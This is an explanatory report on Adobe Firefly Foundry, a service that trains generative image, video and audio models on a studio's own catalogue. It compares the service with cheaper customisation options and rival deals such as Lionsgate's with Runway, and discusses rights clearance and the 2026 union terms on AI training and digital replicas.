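# Adobe Firefly Foundry: training generative AI models on a studio's own films and characters

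## What Adobe announced and what the service is

Adobe Firefly Foundry is a service in which Adobe, the software company behind Photoshop, retrains its own generative AI models on material a customer owns. A film studio might supply finished films, character designs and sound recordings from a franchise. Adobe's engineers would use them to make a private version of the models. The studio's artists could then use it to generate new images, video, audio, 3D objects and vector graphics (drawings made of shapes and lines rather than pixels) in the look of that franchise. Adobe sells the service to large companies of many kinds. The first two customers it named were Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's theme parks, and the retailer Home Depot.

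Firefly is a family of generative models that Adobe launched in 2023. It is also the name of an app where Adobe now offers other companies' models alongside its own (Adobe, 2026). Foundry starts from Adobe's own models.

### Why a general model cannot draw a studio's characters

A generative model is software that produces something new, such as a picture or a piece of music, in response to a request, usually a written one called a prompt. It is built through machine learning, so it learns what a dragon looks like from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) quotes the definition in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025): machine learning concerns systems that can "automatically learn and improve based on data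 or experience".

An image model contains a neural network, which is a very long calculation. It combines numbers that stand for the prompt with stored numbers, called parameters or weights, to produce numbers that stand for the colours of a picture. A modern network has billions of weights. According to the Copyright Office's report, as covered in PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate*, programmers write the code that fixes the network's basic structure, but the weights reflect patterns from the training data.

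Training sets the parameters, which typically start out random. Many image generators use a method called diffusion. The training software adds random noise to a captioned picture and runs the network to estimate the noise. It then measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After a huge number of rounds, the network can start from only noise and a caption, and remove the noise step by step to produce a picture that fits the caption.

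The finished model generates images from its parameters alone, so a word in the prompt can guide the image only if training linked that word to something visible. "Fox" works because the training data included many foxes. The name of the fox hero of a studio's animated series does nothing useful if the series wasn't in the training data. An artist can instead describe the character as a grey fox in a torn green coat, and the model will generate a fox that matches. But many different foxes fit that description, so the next request will probably produce a different one.

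Adobe deliberately leaves most studios' current characters out of the training data for its general Firefly models. *Adobe MAX 2025* (Kirkpatrick and Patience, 2025) notes that Adobe trains these models on content that it has licensed or that is in the public domain. A studio's current characters are usually neither. "The base models don't understand brand or franchise," Hannah Elsakr, the Adobe vice president in charge of new generative AI businesses, said in FastForward's *Adobe now lets every company bring its own branding to Firefly models*. (A base model is a general-purpose model before anyone adapts it to a customer.) In Fast Company Middle East's *Adobe just built an industrial-grade AI weapon for the world’s biggest brands*, she said, "We consider that a feature, not a bug."

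That is reasonable from Adobe's side, because an ordinary subscriber is less likely to publish a picture that infringes a studio's rights if Firefly cannot draw the studio's hero. This is part of what Adobe is selling when it calls the models "commercially safe". But the studio that owns the hero has every right to such pictures and cannot get them either. Adobe already had a self-serve product, Firefly Custom Models, that adapts an image model to a single subject or style, but customers told Elsakr that they wanted a model of their whole world. Adobe created Foundry to meet that demand. Its engineers resume the training of a Firefly model with the customer's material added, a process the company calls deep tuning.

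### Two launches in October 2025

Adobe announced the service twice in eight days. On 20 October 2025 it introduced "Adobe AI Foundry", which Investing.com's *Adobe launches AI Foundry to build custom generative AI models for businesses* (2025) covered the same day. On 28 October, at its annual conference Adobe MAX in Los Angeles, Adobe (2025) announced "Adobe Firefly Foundry". Both names refer to the same service. Adobe promised "pixel-perfect, brand-protected" output in both announcements, and Elsakr's second statement reuses much of the wording of her first. Adobe did not explain the name change in the release. It may have wanted to avoid confusion with Microsoft's existing Azure AI Foundry, which The Letter Two's *Adobe AI Foundry Builds Custom Generative Models for Brands* (2025) mentioned on launch day, but this is a guess.

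Later coverage is inconsistent about when Foundry was announced. TechRadar's *Think AI is just for deepfakes?* dates the first announcement to MAX, where Adobe introduced the present name, but Adobe had announced the service eight days earlier. No Film School's *Adobe Continues Its Double Down on AI With Launch of Firefly Foundry* treats the film-industry announcement of January 2026 as the launch. Some of the first reports also got the technology slightly wrong. The Letter Two and SiliconANGLE's *Adobe’s AI Foundry service lets companies create branded versions* (2025) both describe the models as large language models, which generate text, but Adobe's list of what Foundry models produce doesn't include text.

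In October, Adobe pitched the service mostly for marketing, arguing that big brands need more pictures than their staff can make and that a general model gets the brand wrong. Elsakr's example in Fast Company Middle East was a company that advertises eight products through 15 channels in 35 languages, with a few refreshes a year, and supposedly needs half a million separate pieces of content. Reaching that total would take about 120 refreshes a year, because eight times 15 times 35 is only 4,200. Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, already saw film companies as possible buyers, and told SiliconANGLE that the service would suit "brands like Disney, Netflix and Paramount".

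At the launch, Adobe also brought in the team behind Invoke, a start-up that made AI image tools for professional artists. Kent Keirsey had started Invoke as an open-source project in 2022, according to The Letter Two, and it had raised $3.8 million in seed funding. Its business was close to Foundry's, since from 2024 it had sold companies a platform for running image models trained on their own intellectual property. The Letter Two and FastForward both reported an acquisition, and The Letter Two added that Adobe had disclosed no financial terms. The companies describe only a team joining Adobe. Adobe wrote in the MAX release that the Invoke team "has joined" the Foundry team, and Invoke's closure notice, *Hosted Service Discontinued*, likewise describes the founding team as joining Adobe. Invoke's paying customers lost the hosted service when it closed in October 2025, but the open-source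 software continues under two other developers.

### What Adobe supplies

According to the MAX release, a customer gets models for images, video, audio, vector graphics and 3D, and a management application for testing what the models generate and controlling which staff have access. Artists can use the models outside that application, through Creative Cloud (the subscription bundle that includes Photoshop and Premiere), the Firefly app, the simpler design tool Express, and GenStudio, Adobe's system for producing marketing content. According to VentureBeat's *Adobe Foundry wants to rebuild Firefly for your brand*, Adobe also deploys Foundry models through Firefly Services, a programming interface that lets a company's own software send requests to a model.

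Adobe's staff are the more unusual part of the package. The company assigns applied scientists, who handle the machine learning, and "forward-deployed" engineers, who work alongside the customer's own teams. On Adobe's product page the work runs in four steps:

- Adobe's specialists assess the customer's business needs, its production methods and its intellectual property.
- They train the model and design the workflows around it.
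- They test the output for quality and against the brand's guidelines.
- They connect the model to Adobe's products and to the customer's other systems.

Fast Company Middle East likened this to hiring a consultancy, and reported that first results alone can take a couple of months. Forrester's *Adobe’s Firefly Foundry Reveals A Creative Technology Split Screen* (2025) described it as going against the market, because Amazon, Google, Canva and the advertising group WPP were all releasing tools that customers could run themselves. Adobe argues that it should do the work because customers lack the skills. Companies "can't hire 300 PhDs", as Kirkpatrick and Patience report the argument. This is plausible for a retailer but less so for a company the size of Disney, which has its own research staff and may be drawn more by Adobe's base models and by software that its artists already use.

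### The January 2026 announcement to film and television

On 22 January 2026 Adobe presented Foundry to the media and entertainment industry in a blog post. The technology was the same as in October, but the audience and the list of uses had changed. Adobe again listed five kinds of output (images, video, audio, 3D and vector), now "with a complete understanding of a brand or franchise's creative universe", which is a large claim to make without a test. Adobe suggested that studios could make short social-media stories that add characters and story arcs to a franchise, and fill screens in theme parks and pop-up venues. Directors and storyboard artists could work out their ideas before filming, which Adobe called "fixing in Pre". Crews could compare options for a shot on set and review the day's footage faster. Editors and effects artists could add missing shots or correct scenes without a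 costly reshoot.

The post also carried a list of partners:

| Kind of partner | Names |
|---|---|
| Talent agencies | Creative Artists Agency (CAA), United Talent Agency (UTA), William Morris Endeavor (WME) |
| "Hybrid and AI-native" film studios | B5 Studios, Promise Advanced Imagination |
| Design and visual effects studio | Cantina Creative |
| Directors | David Ayer (*Suicide Squad*), Jaume Collet-Serra (*Black Adam*, *Jungle Cruise*) |
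| Research and education | Parsons School of Design, Whistling Woods Film School, Wonder Studios |

Adobe did not define "partner", and the published statements suggest different arrangements. Jamie Byrne of Promise spoke of integrating Foundry into the company's workflow, which makes Promise sound like a customer. Sean Bailey, the founder of B5, was pleased to "bring our creative and technical expertise to Firefly Foundry", which makes B5 sound more like a supplier. Bryan Lourd of CAA looked forward to eventually offering the tools to the agency's clients. Collet-Serra said the models "can support us" in finding efficient ways to work. UTA, WME, Cantina and Ayer are listed without statements. Adobe was most specific about the education partners, with whom it planned research, teaching resources and a curriculum on AI in creative fields.

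Adobe did not specify whether any of the film partners had paid for the service, handed over material or received a model. Its post contains no test results and no finished production made with Foundry. Adobe wrote that 85 percent of the films premiering at that year's Sundance festival had used its tools, but this figure covers Adobe's software in general and is not evidence about Foundry.

The choice of names is also odd because Foundry needs a catalogue, meaning films, artwork and recordings that the customer has the right to use for training. Talent agencies represent people and do not usually own films. Directors seldom own theirs either: *Suicide Squad* belongs to Warner Bros. and *Jungle Cruise* to Disney. Most of the January partners could give Foundry credibility with artists, but they would need the agreement of a rights holder who was not on the list to build a model of a famous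 franchise. Adobe used firmer language for a separate group, none of them film studios, describing Home Depot, Walt Disney Imagineering and the Saudi AI company HUMAIN as "already working with" Foundry.

### The rest of 2026, and who can buy the service

On 16 March, Adobe (2026) announced a partnership with the chip designer NVIDIA that covers Foundry and the next generation of Firefly models. Foundry is to use NVIDIA's computing hardware, software libraries and openly released models, which Adobe expects to make customers' models faster and more flexible. The two companies also plan to sell the service together to enterprises worldwide. Adobe gave no figures for the gain in speed, and it describes the agreement as non-binding in the risk statement at the end of the release.

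The next two announcements concerned Disney. On 16 June, Adobe (2026) announced a collaboration with the research arm of Imagineering on theme park design. On 9 November, at MAX in Miami Beach, Adobe (2026) and The Walt Disney Company announced a multi-year alliance in which Adobe will build Foundry models tailored to Disney's properties. Adobe (2026) wrote in a companion post that the first projects at StudioLAB, the innovation group of Disney's film studios, focus on custom models for post-production and visual effects. According to the alliance announcement, joint projects with StudioLAB were already underway, but the announcement included no results from them.

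Foundry is still not on general sale. In late November 2026, Adobe's introduction to the service listed it as "available today to select enterprise customers", without giving the number of customers or Adobe's selection criteria. The product page has no price or download, so interested companies have to contact Adobe. TechRadar had found the same in January, and No Film School warned at the time that this did not sound like something for "regular filmmakers".

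## Choosing how much to customise a model

A studio that wants pictures of its own characters does not have to start with Foundry. It can attach a few reference pictures to a request and use a general model as it stands, or it can go as far as adapting a model on its own computers. The main options differ in how much material and patience they need:

| Option | Material needed | Who trains the model | Time before first use | Known price | Main limit |
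|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model with reference images | A few pictures per request | Nobody | None | An ordinary subscription | The model keeps nothing between requests |
| Firefly Custom Models | 10 to 30 still images | The studio's artist, with Adobe's software | 30 minutes to several hours | About $2 to train, 8 cents per image | One concept per model, still images only |
| Foundry | A catalogue in several media, with no published minimum | Adobe's engineers | A couple of months | Not public | Open only to customers Adobe selects |
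| Custom model from another supplier | Set by contract | The supplier | Not public | Not public | Few public results |
| In-house model | Whatever the studio can supply | The studio | Depends on its staff | Licence, computing and salaries | The studio needs its own specialists |

### Reference images

Many image models accept pictures as well as words. An artist could attach three drawings of the fox hero, ask for him on the deck of a ship, and get a fox that resembles the drawings. The software turns both the drawings and the prompt into numbers that guide the removal of noise. The model's weights don't change, so the artist has to attach the drawings again next time.

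Models differ in how many reference images they accept. Runway, which makes AI video models and sells access to other companies' models, added two image models in November 2026. Kling 4.0 Image accepts up to 10 reference images and Minimax H3 Image up to 16, according to Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog*. Adobe's customers can also choose between models, as the Firefly app offered more than 30 by March 2026, including some from Google, OpenAI and Runway.

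This is a good way to try out ideas because it needs no training, and the artist can switch models if one draws the fox badly. But 16 pictures cannot cover a franchise, or even one character very thoroughly. If they show the fox's coat only from the front, the model has to fill in the back, and may do so differently in the next shot.

Adobe has been working to make attaching references easier. On 18 June 2026, Adobe (2026) previewed Elements, a Firefly feature that lets artists save characters, locations and objects and reuse them in later images. Adobe did not explain how it works, but it probably stores reference pictures without retraining a model. Elements was in private beta with a waitlist when it was announced. Adobe described it as a way to save things "you've already created", so a studio with a character from 1995 might first have to get an accurate version into Firefly.

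If Elements works well, a small production could have recurring characters and locations without training a model. Such continuity was part of the reason to want Foundry in October 2025.

### Firefly Custom Models

Firefly Custom Models changes the model itself, though only for one subject or one style. Adobe first sold it to large companies, then opened a public beta in March 2026. Adobe described the beta as suited to "ideation in character, illustration and photographic styles", which is a modest claim, since ideation is the stage when artists are still trying out ideas. Individuals and small teams were still using a beta in October 2026. Large companies have their own edition with more controls over sharing. Custom models also work inside Photoshop.

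An artist can do the whole job from a web page. The steps in Adobe's *Create and train custom models* are roughly these:

- The artist chooses a subject or a style and uploads 10 to 30 images, in JPG or PNG format. The images should vary in the ways the artist wants the results to vary, for example in viewpoint and background.
- Firefly writes a caption for each image and a set of tags. The artist corrects them.
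- For a character or object, the artist makes up a unique name, called a concept ID, and uses it in every caption. Training links the name to the character, so the name then works in prompts.
- Firefly analyses the set and recommends improvements. The artist makes them and starts the training, which takes between 30 minutes and several hours.

Adobe advises users to wait for a score of at least 85 from the analysis before they train. Firefly gives this score before there is a model to test, so a high score does not guarantee that the model will draw the character correctly.

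Training a model costs only about $2 on Adobe's Firefly Premium plan, and each image costs about 8 cents. Adobe charges 500 credits for training and 20 credits per image, and credits come with its subscriptions. CostBench's *All Adobe Firefly Plans & Pricing*, last checked on 19 November 2026, lists the Premium plan at $199.99 a month, and Toolradar's *Plans, hidden costs, and alternatives compared* lists that plan's allowance as 50,000 credits, so a credit costs about 0.4 cents. One month's allowance would cover models of ten characters and 2,250 images. Credits may cost more on smaller plans, and large companies negotiate their own terms.

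A studio gives up breadth, since Adobe tells users to train separate models for different characters, styles, colour palettes and visual tones. A series with 40 characters and locations would need 40 models. Training them would cost only about $80, but no single model would contain the whole cast. To put the fox and his sister in one picture, an artist would probably have to generate them separately and combine them in Photoshop, matching the light and their relative heights by eye.

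Users also cannot retrain a finished model. If the fox gets a new coat in the second season, the artist has to train another model from a new set of images. Adobe hosts the models, and the studio can use them only through Adobe's platform. Custom Models does not make video, sound or 3D objects, which rules it out for much of a film studio's work.

### What Foundry adds

Foundry mainly adds a single model, or a connected set of models, that covers many concepts. Ray Wang of Constellation Research picked out this "multi-concept training" in FastForward's report from the launch. In principle, an artist could ask for the fox, his sister and their ship in one prompt and get all of them in the right style and at the right sizes. Adobe also promises models that cover "character relationships" and "shot logic" (presumably how a franchise tends to frame and order its shots), but it has not published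 a test of either.

Foundry also goes beyond still images, and Adobe can update the models as a franchise changes. Adobe describes the output as "final-pixel", an industry term for images good enough to appear in the finished work, which is a much stronger claim than "ideation". Some of the difference may be marketing, since Adobe sells both products and needs to give customers a reason to buy the more expensive one.

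The research firm Forrester wrote that most vendors offered only "surface-level solutions" to companies that wanted output consistent with their brands. It said Foundry went further by keeping characters and styles consistent across advertising, products and a company's own media, and considered it ideal for media companies, retailers and makers of consumer goods. However, Forrester published this about a week after Adobe MAX and cited no output from a customer's model. Its assessment is good evidence that few competitors offered a comparable service, but does little to show that the service works.

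Adobe's cheaper products have also improved since Forrester contrasted Foundry with the market's move towards self-serve tools. At that time, most individual artists could not yet train a custom model in Firefly, and Elements did not exist. A studio that needs only a few characters in still pictures now seems to have little reason to start with Foundry. The case for Foundry is now limited to productions that need several characters together, video and 3D, or images that can go straight into a film.

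### Price and time

Adobe has not published a price list for Foundry, and CostBench lists prices for Firefly subscriptions but none for Foundry.

Two reports from October and November 2025 describe how Adobe charges for these models. According to SiliconANGLE, Adobe planned to charge by how much customers used their models rather than by the number of people with access, as it usually does. Forrester wrote that the price reflected the scope of the project, the number of experts and the timeline. Both can be true if Adobe charges a fee to build the model and then charges for each use. Neither report gave a figure, and Adobe may have changed its terms since.

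If a studio paid one fee to build a model and another to use it, the building fee would be the same however many images its artists made, so a studio that made few would pay a lot for each. The usage charge would also make it expensive for artists to experiment freely, which is much of the appeal of generative tools in early design work.

The only public figure for how long a Foundry model takes is a couple of months to first results, reported in Fast Company Middle East. Adobe has not said how long a finished model typically takes. A studio could train a Firefly custom model in an afternoon and learn something about which characters are hard to reproduce before it commits to months of work with Adobe.

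### The half-million example

Adobe's case for Foundry began with volume. Elsakr's imaginary company, which uses 35 languages, needs 4,200 pieces of content per refresh. The Fast Company Middle East article gives a total of half a million pieces for four refreshes a year, but four refreshes would need only 16,800. The half-million figure seems to belong to the schedule Elsakr described for social media, "probably three refreshes a week". That schedule gives a roughly similar total of 655,200 pieces a year (4,200 × 156). Elsakr's next figure, "millions and millions", would need more products or some other multiplier that the article does not mention.

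Most of the 655,200 pieces would not need a new picture, because changing the language of an advertisement usually changes only the words. In a single language, three refreshes a week come to 18,720 pictures a year, and some of those would be the same picture cropped for different channels.

At 8 cents each, 18,720 pictures from Firefly Custom Models would cost about $1,500, and the full 655,200 would cost about $52,000. Real teams reject many attempts, so they would spend several times as much, but the sums are still small for a company with customers in 35 languages. Needing many pictures is a good reason to use generative AI, but it does little to justify choosing Foundry over Custom Models. Accuracy is a better reason, because if a simpler model gets the product or the character wrong most of the time, staff have to check and repair thousands of pictures, at far more than 8 cents each.

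A film studio needs fewer results but has to be much stricter about each one. Suppose that a film has 2,000 shots, that 200 of them need generated material, and that artists make 50 attempts at each. That is 10,000 generations for a film that may take years to make. Translation adds almost no generations, because dubbing a film does not change its pictures. But each accepted shot has to match the shots before and after it on a cinema screen, where a wrong button on a coat may be visible.

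Foundry is harder to justify for a single film than for a franchise, where a company can spread the cost of building the model over sequels, posters, games, toys and theme parks. Disney, which chose Adobe in November 2026, can use Adobe's tools for its parks and cruise ships as well as its films. An independent producer with one finished film and no franchise would have little to spread the cost over.

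### Lionsgate and Runway

The best-documented attempt to build a model for a film studio began a year before Foundry. In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, agreed to have Runway adapt its video models to the studio's productions. Fortune (2024) reported that Lionsgate would be the only source of the added data and, at first, the only user of the model. Runway declined to discuss the financial terms. According to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*, Lionsgate wanted the model for storyboards and other preparation before filming, and for editing and special effects afterwards. One of its executives hoped to save "millions and millions of dollars".

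A year later the project seemed to have stalled. In TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?*, two people familiar with the situation said that one custom model, trained on Lionsgate's limited library, was not enough for the large projects the studio had in mind. "The Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model," said one person of the library, which has more than 20,000 film and television titles. The same person thought Disney's catalog was also too small.

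Lionsgate told TheWrap that it was still pursuing AI on "several fronts as planned". It pointed out that the Runway deal was not exclusive, and said it would use tools from Runway and other companies on several productions it did not name. These statements do not address the claim about the library. Runway did not respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with how these models work. Runway started from models that had already learned from other data how cloth hangs and how people walk, as Adobe does with Foundry. A studio that trained a video generator from scratch would need an enormous amount of footage to teach it those things before it learned anything about John Wick. An AI expert quoted by TheWrap made this point about physics, lighting and human muscles. Firefly Custom Models can learn a character from 30 pictures because they also start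 from a trained model.

More plausibly, the library was too small for what Lionsgate's executives had promised. Michael Burns, the studio's vice chairman, had boasted to New York magazine's Vulture that AI could turn one of the studio's action franchises into an anime film within three hours. More footage from Lionsgate would not have fixed the faults of the general models of the time. TheWrap's expert noted that even Google's Veo 3, trained on far more video, had trouble matching lips to speech. Video models have improved since September 2025, so this weakness may matter less now. Still, a studio that buys a Foundry model will probably inherit the weaknesses of Adobe's own video model.

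TheWrap's sources also said that productions need several models because each has different strengths. A library given to one supplier improves only that supplier's models. Artists can use other companies' models in Firefly, which partly solves this problem, but those models would not be trained on the studio's library. Jonathan Yunger, chief executive of Arcana Labs, advised studios to use AI for narrower jobs, such as changing backgrounds or making custom models of particular sets. Yunger has a commercial interest in this advice because Arcana sells a platform that combines many models, but starting small seems sensible for Foundry customers too.

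The partnership survived, and on 11 June 2026 the companies announced that Lionsgate had taken a stake in Runway and that they would develop new productions together, starting with a series of short episodes based on existing Lionsgate properties. Chitwood (2026) noted in *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* that they did not reveal which franchises they would use. According to Broadcast's *Short-form series in works that will tap US studio’s IP*, Lionsgate put no cash into Runway and the size of its stake is not public.

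The announcement does not mention the custom model. Runway (2026) described the 2024 deal as a partnership "using Runway's tools" for planning, storyboards and finished frames, and wrote that the new series would draw on "Runway's generative models". Lionsgate may have a private model that the companies saw no reason to mention, but it seems more likely that the studio now relies mostly on improved general models. If so, the first big studio to order a custom model has moved towards a cheaper option, which should worry anyone planning to spend heavily on Foundry.

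### Moonvalley and the in-house route

Moonvalley competes more directly with Adobe in promising cleanly sourced training data. In March 2025 it introduced Marey, a video model developed over a year with Asteria, a film and animation studio that works with generative AI. Moonvalley said it trained Marey only on data it owned or licensed. According to PetaPixel's *Moonvalley Releases Marey, an ‘Ethical’ AI Video Tool Built for Pro Filmmakers* (2025), Asteria's team took part in six months of research and three months of outside testing before the model's release.

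Marey went on sale by subscription in July 2025, starting at under $15. Moonvalley also offered large customers "custom models leveraging proprietary IP", which is close to what Adobe sells as Foundry. The base Marey model has camera controls and other features for filmmakers, which may appeal to a director more than Adobe's range of media. But Marey only makes video, while Adobe can put Foundry models inside Photoshop and Premiere, which many studios' artists already use every day. A studio that mainly wants video should at least ask both companies for a trial on the same material.

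A studio can also customise a model itself. Stability AI, which makes image, video, audio and 3D models, licenses customers to run its models on their own computers. Invoke's open-source software lets artists work with image models without Adobe. With a self-hosted model, a studio could keep unreleased designs on its own machines, choose when to retrain, and continue using a version its artists liked even after the supplier had replaced it.

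In return, the studio would have to hire people to prepare the data, train the models and keep them running. It would also need to check how the supplier obtained the original training data, and it might have to do without the legal protection a large vendor can offer. For most studios, this is probably too much work for one production. A large animation or effects company that already has its own engineers and computers could reasonably start with a single character or set and compare the result with a $2 Firefly model.

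## Clearing the right to train on a studio's catalogue

Before Adobe can train a model, the studio has to work out which material it has the right to hand over. Most catalogues contain a lot of material that the studio may show but does not own. *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* is an extreme case. Disney made the film with Steven Spielberg's company Amblin, and Bugs Bunny, a Warner Bros. character, shares a scene in it with Mickey Mouse. Bugs's appearance in the film does not give Disney the right to generate new pictures of him.

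Adobe leaves most of the rights clearance to the customer. Elsakr told VentureBeat that a company could bring "whatever they have a license to contribute". A studio with decades of films may not know what that includes. The answer is in each film's chain of title, the series of contracts through which the studio acquired its rights. Those contracts were written to let the studio release and sell the film, and few of the older ones are likely to mention training a model.

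### What owning a film covers

A film's copyright owner can decide who may copy it. Training requires copies, so the owner's permission is the natural starting point. Some AI companies argue that American law lets them train on copyrighted work without permission, but a studio that relied on this argument would give up much of what it pays Adobe for.

An American studio's rights to drawings and designs depend mainly on a rule called work made for hire. Under this rule, an employer is the legal author of whatever its employees create as part of their jobs. A freelancer's contribution to a film can have the same status, but only if both sides signed a written agreement saying so. Without one, the freelancer keeps the copyright unless they transferred it in some other way. A salaried artist's character design is therefore easy to clear, but clearing a freelancer's background painting from 1998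 may depend on whether anyone can find the contract. Rejected designs and pitch drawings could be even harder to clear, because nobody had to check the paperwork for art that never reached the screen.

Songs usually involve two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, often with different owners. A film licence typically lets the studio play the song over particular scenes, but is unlikely to let Adobe train a model on it to make music. Studios usually keep dialogue, music and effects on separate tracks for foreign dubbing, so they can supply a film's sound without its songs. A painting on the wall of a set is harder to remove. The studio may have to crop the shot, leave it out or ask the painter for permission.

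Co-producers may own part of a film. American law normally lets one co-owner grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the other, as long as they share the profits. Many other countries require every co-owner's consent, and the co-production contract may set its own rule. A distributor may only have the right to release a film in certain countries for a set number of years. A library of 20,000 titles, like Lionsgate's, could therefore yield a much smaller training set.

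Performers have rights in their faces and voices that a studio does not get just by owning the film. Many American states restrict the commercial use of a person's likeness, and union agreements add rules about copying a performance.

Finally, some characters in a studio's films may belong to someone else. A studio that adapts a comic book may own its film but only license the hero from the publisher, perhaps for three films and a fixed list of products. It would need the publisher's permission to train a model on the character, and the two would have to agree on what happens to the model when the licence ends.

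### What Adobe has disclosed about its check

Adobe includes "IP collection and validation" in the Foundry process and describes it as "helping ensure the assets used to develop the model are appropriate from the outset". It has not published how it does this. Adobe's lawyers might read the studio's contracts, or Adobe might only ask the studio to promise that it has the rights.

According to VentureBeat, Adobe's staff help the customer identify the data, which the customer then sends to Adobe by secure transfer for tagging. Someone tagging frames would probably notice a famous character such as Bugs Bunny, but could not tell from a frame that the person who painted the background never signed a contract. The studio's lawyers have to find that out, and they should do it before training starts, because deleting a file afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it. Adobe would probably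 have to train the model again.

### What the unions have agreed about training

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) each reached a four-year agreement with the big studios in 2026. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, called the spring round complete once the directors had ratified theirs (AMPTP, 2026). Animation artists mostly work under older agreements that the Animation Guild and its parent union negotiated.

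None of these agreements bans a studio from training a model on members' work. After the previous round, in 2023, SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* told members that no guild had won a ban or a requirement for express consent. The 2026 agreements added a duty to tell the unions about some deals:

| Agreement | Runs until | Ban on training | Notice to the union | Talks about pay for training |
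|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | May 2030 | No | For some licences | Company must discuss it on request |
| SAG-AFTRA, film and television | June 2030 | No | For some licences | Company must discuss it on request |
| DGA | 2030 | No | For some licences | Reported duty to bargain |
| Walt Disney Animation Studios artists | 2027 | No | No clause on training | No clause on training |

The limits on the notice duty matter for Foundry. Under the WGA's (2026) agreement, a company must notify the guild when it licenses writers' material to an outside company for training, but only if it is paid for the licence and the resulting AI system is "public-facing" and commercially available. If the guild asks, the company must then meet with it to discuss the licence, including any pay.

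An ordinary Foundry project would probably fail two of these tests. The studio pays Adobe instead of receiving a licence fee, and the model is private. Elsakr told VentureBeat that Adobe never adds a customer's material to the base Firefly model that everyone else uses. On this reading, a studio could have a model trained on its scripts and films without notifying the WGA. The guild could still ask about the project, because companies must meet it at least twice a year on request to discuss their use of generative AI. A studio that opened its model to fans would come closer to having to notify the guild, although it would still have to receive money for licensing the material.

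The guild describes the duty to give notice slightly more broadly than the contract does. WGA's *Know Your Rights* includes licences for "the produced projects based on those scripts", while the contract refers to "literary material", so a studio that licensed only finished films might dispute whether it had to give notice. The guild also reserves the right to argue that its agreement or other law already prohibits training on writers' material. It could still bring a claim later, but a studio does not have to stop training in the meantime.

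SAG-AFTRA's new duty is nearly identical but concerns performances in the picture or soundtrack. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the same conditions, including payment to the producer and a public-facing system. Over 91 percent of voting members approved the agreement, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

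The directors may have won a slightly stronger term than the writers and actors. A news report, *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, says studios must meet with the DGA when they license material for training and bargain over any pay that may be due. A company that has to bargain must negotiate in good faith, though it need not agree, while one that only has to discuss pay need not negotiate at all. But the same report calls the term consistent with the writers' and actors' agreements, which only require discussion, so "bargain" may be the reporter's loose wording. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) describes the term as a transparency obligation limited to commercial AI systems, which suggests that it would not cover private Foundry models either.

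### Animation artists

The people who drew most of what an animation studio would use to train a Foundry model have the weakest terms on training. The Animation Guild's master agreement, which runs from August 2024 to July 2027, requires producers to tell staff when a project will use generative AI and lets staff ask for a consultation about alternatives. TheWrap's *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee Members* reported that the agreement gives staff no power to refuse. *3 Animation Guild Leaders to Vote Against New Contract* (2024) reported that they also can't stop a studio from training AI on their work.

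The Animation Guild's *Contracts & Wages* lists a separate agreement for Walt Disney Animation Studios. Disney is Foundry's best-known customer. In the text posted by The Animation Guild (2026), the article on AI applies from 29 June 2025. Disney can require artists to use AI systems. It must give advance written notice to anyone who might have to use generative AI and, on request, negotiate over the impact of AI on staff, "as required by law". The article contains nothing about training a model on artists' drawings.

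Disney may also test an AI system on real productions to see whether it works well enough, without triggering the agreement's separate rules on technological change. That would probably cover an early Foundry trial. If the union brings a complaint, the arbitrator can award other remedies but cannot restrict the use of an AI system or its output.

The article protects artists' own faces and voices much more strongly. Disney needs separate written consent to scan either for use in a film, and cannot make consent a condition of the job. An animator can therefore refuse to let Disney copy their voice for a character, but has no such right over their drawings of the character.

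### Digital replicas of performers

Among the rules covering actors, those on digital replicas probably matter more to a Foundry project than the notice duty. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) describes a digital replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology. Producers can make one by scanning the actor, but the 2026 agreement makes clear that a replica built from a film's own footage, with no scan, gets the same protection.

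If Adobe trained a model on a live-action film and the model could then put the lead actor into new scenes, the result would closely resemble a replica made without a scan. The agents' summary leaves open whether the replica would be created when Adobe trained the model or only when an artist generated the actor. A careful studio would get consent before training on anyone recognisable, including people in its older films. In a comparison of bargaining positions on video games, SAG-AFTRA (2025) maintained that its other agreements protect performers against new AI uses regardless of when the original performance took place.

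Several of the other 2026 terms would affect how a studio could use such a model:

- Only people with a legitimate business need may have access to a replica, and the producer must make reasonable efforts to protect it from copying. A studio could not simply switch the model on for everyone with Photoshop.
- If the producer transfers ownership of a replica, it remains responsible for how the new owner treats the performer, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and that company accepts the same obligations.
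- For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. Previously they did not.
- A producer that uses a replica it did not make itself, such as one the actor already had, must pay at least the day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would have earned them.

Consent is worth less if refusing can lose an actor the part. SAG-AFTRA conceded in answers to members that, under the 2023 agreement, a producer could decline to hire someone who would not agree to a replica. The agents' summary of the 2026 terms lists only a requirement that producers have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, and producers do not automatically have to reveal that reason. Disney's animators have a stronger right in this respect than most actors.

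A Foundry model could also generate a realistic person who resembles nobody in particular. The agreement calls this a "Synthetic" when it takes a role for which no actor has been hired. In this case the studio must notify SAG-AFTRA, bargain with it, and show that the Synthetic brings "significant additional value" compared with both an actor and a digital replica of one. The two sides did not define that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, and the union expects each case to take about a month.

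### An animated series, asset by asset

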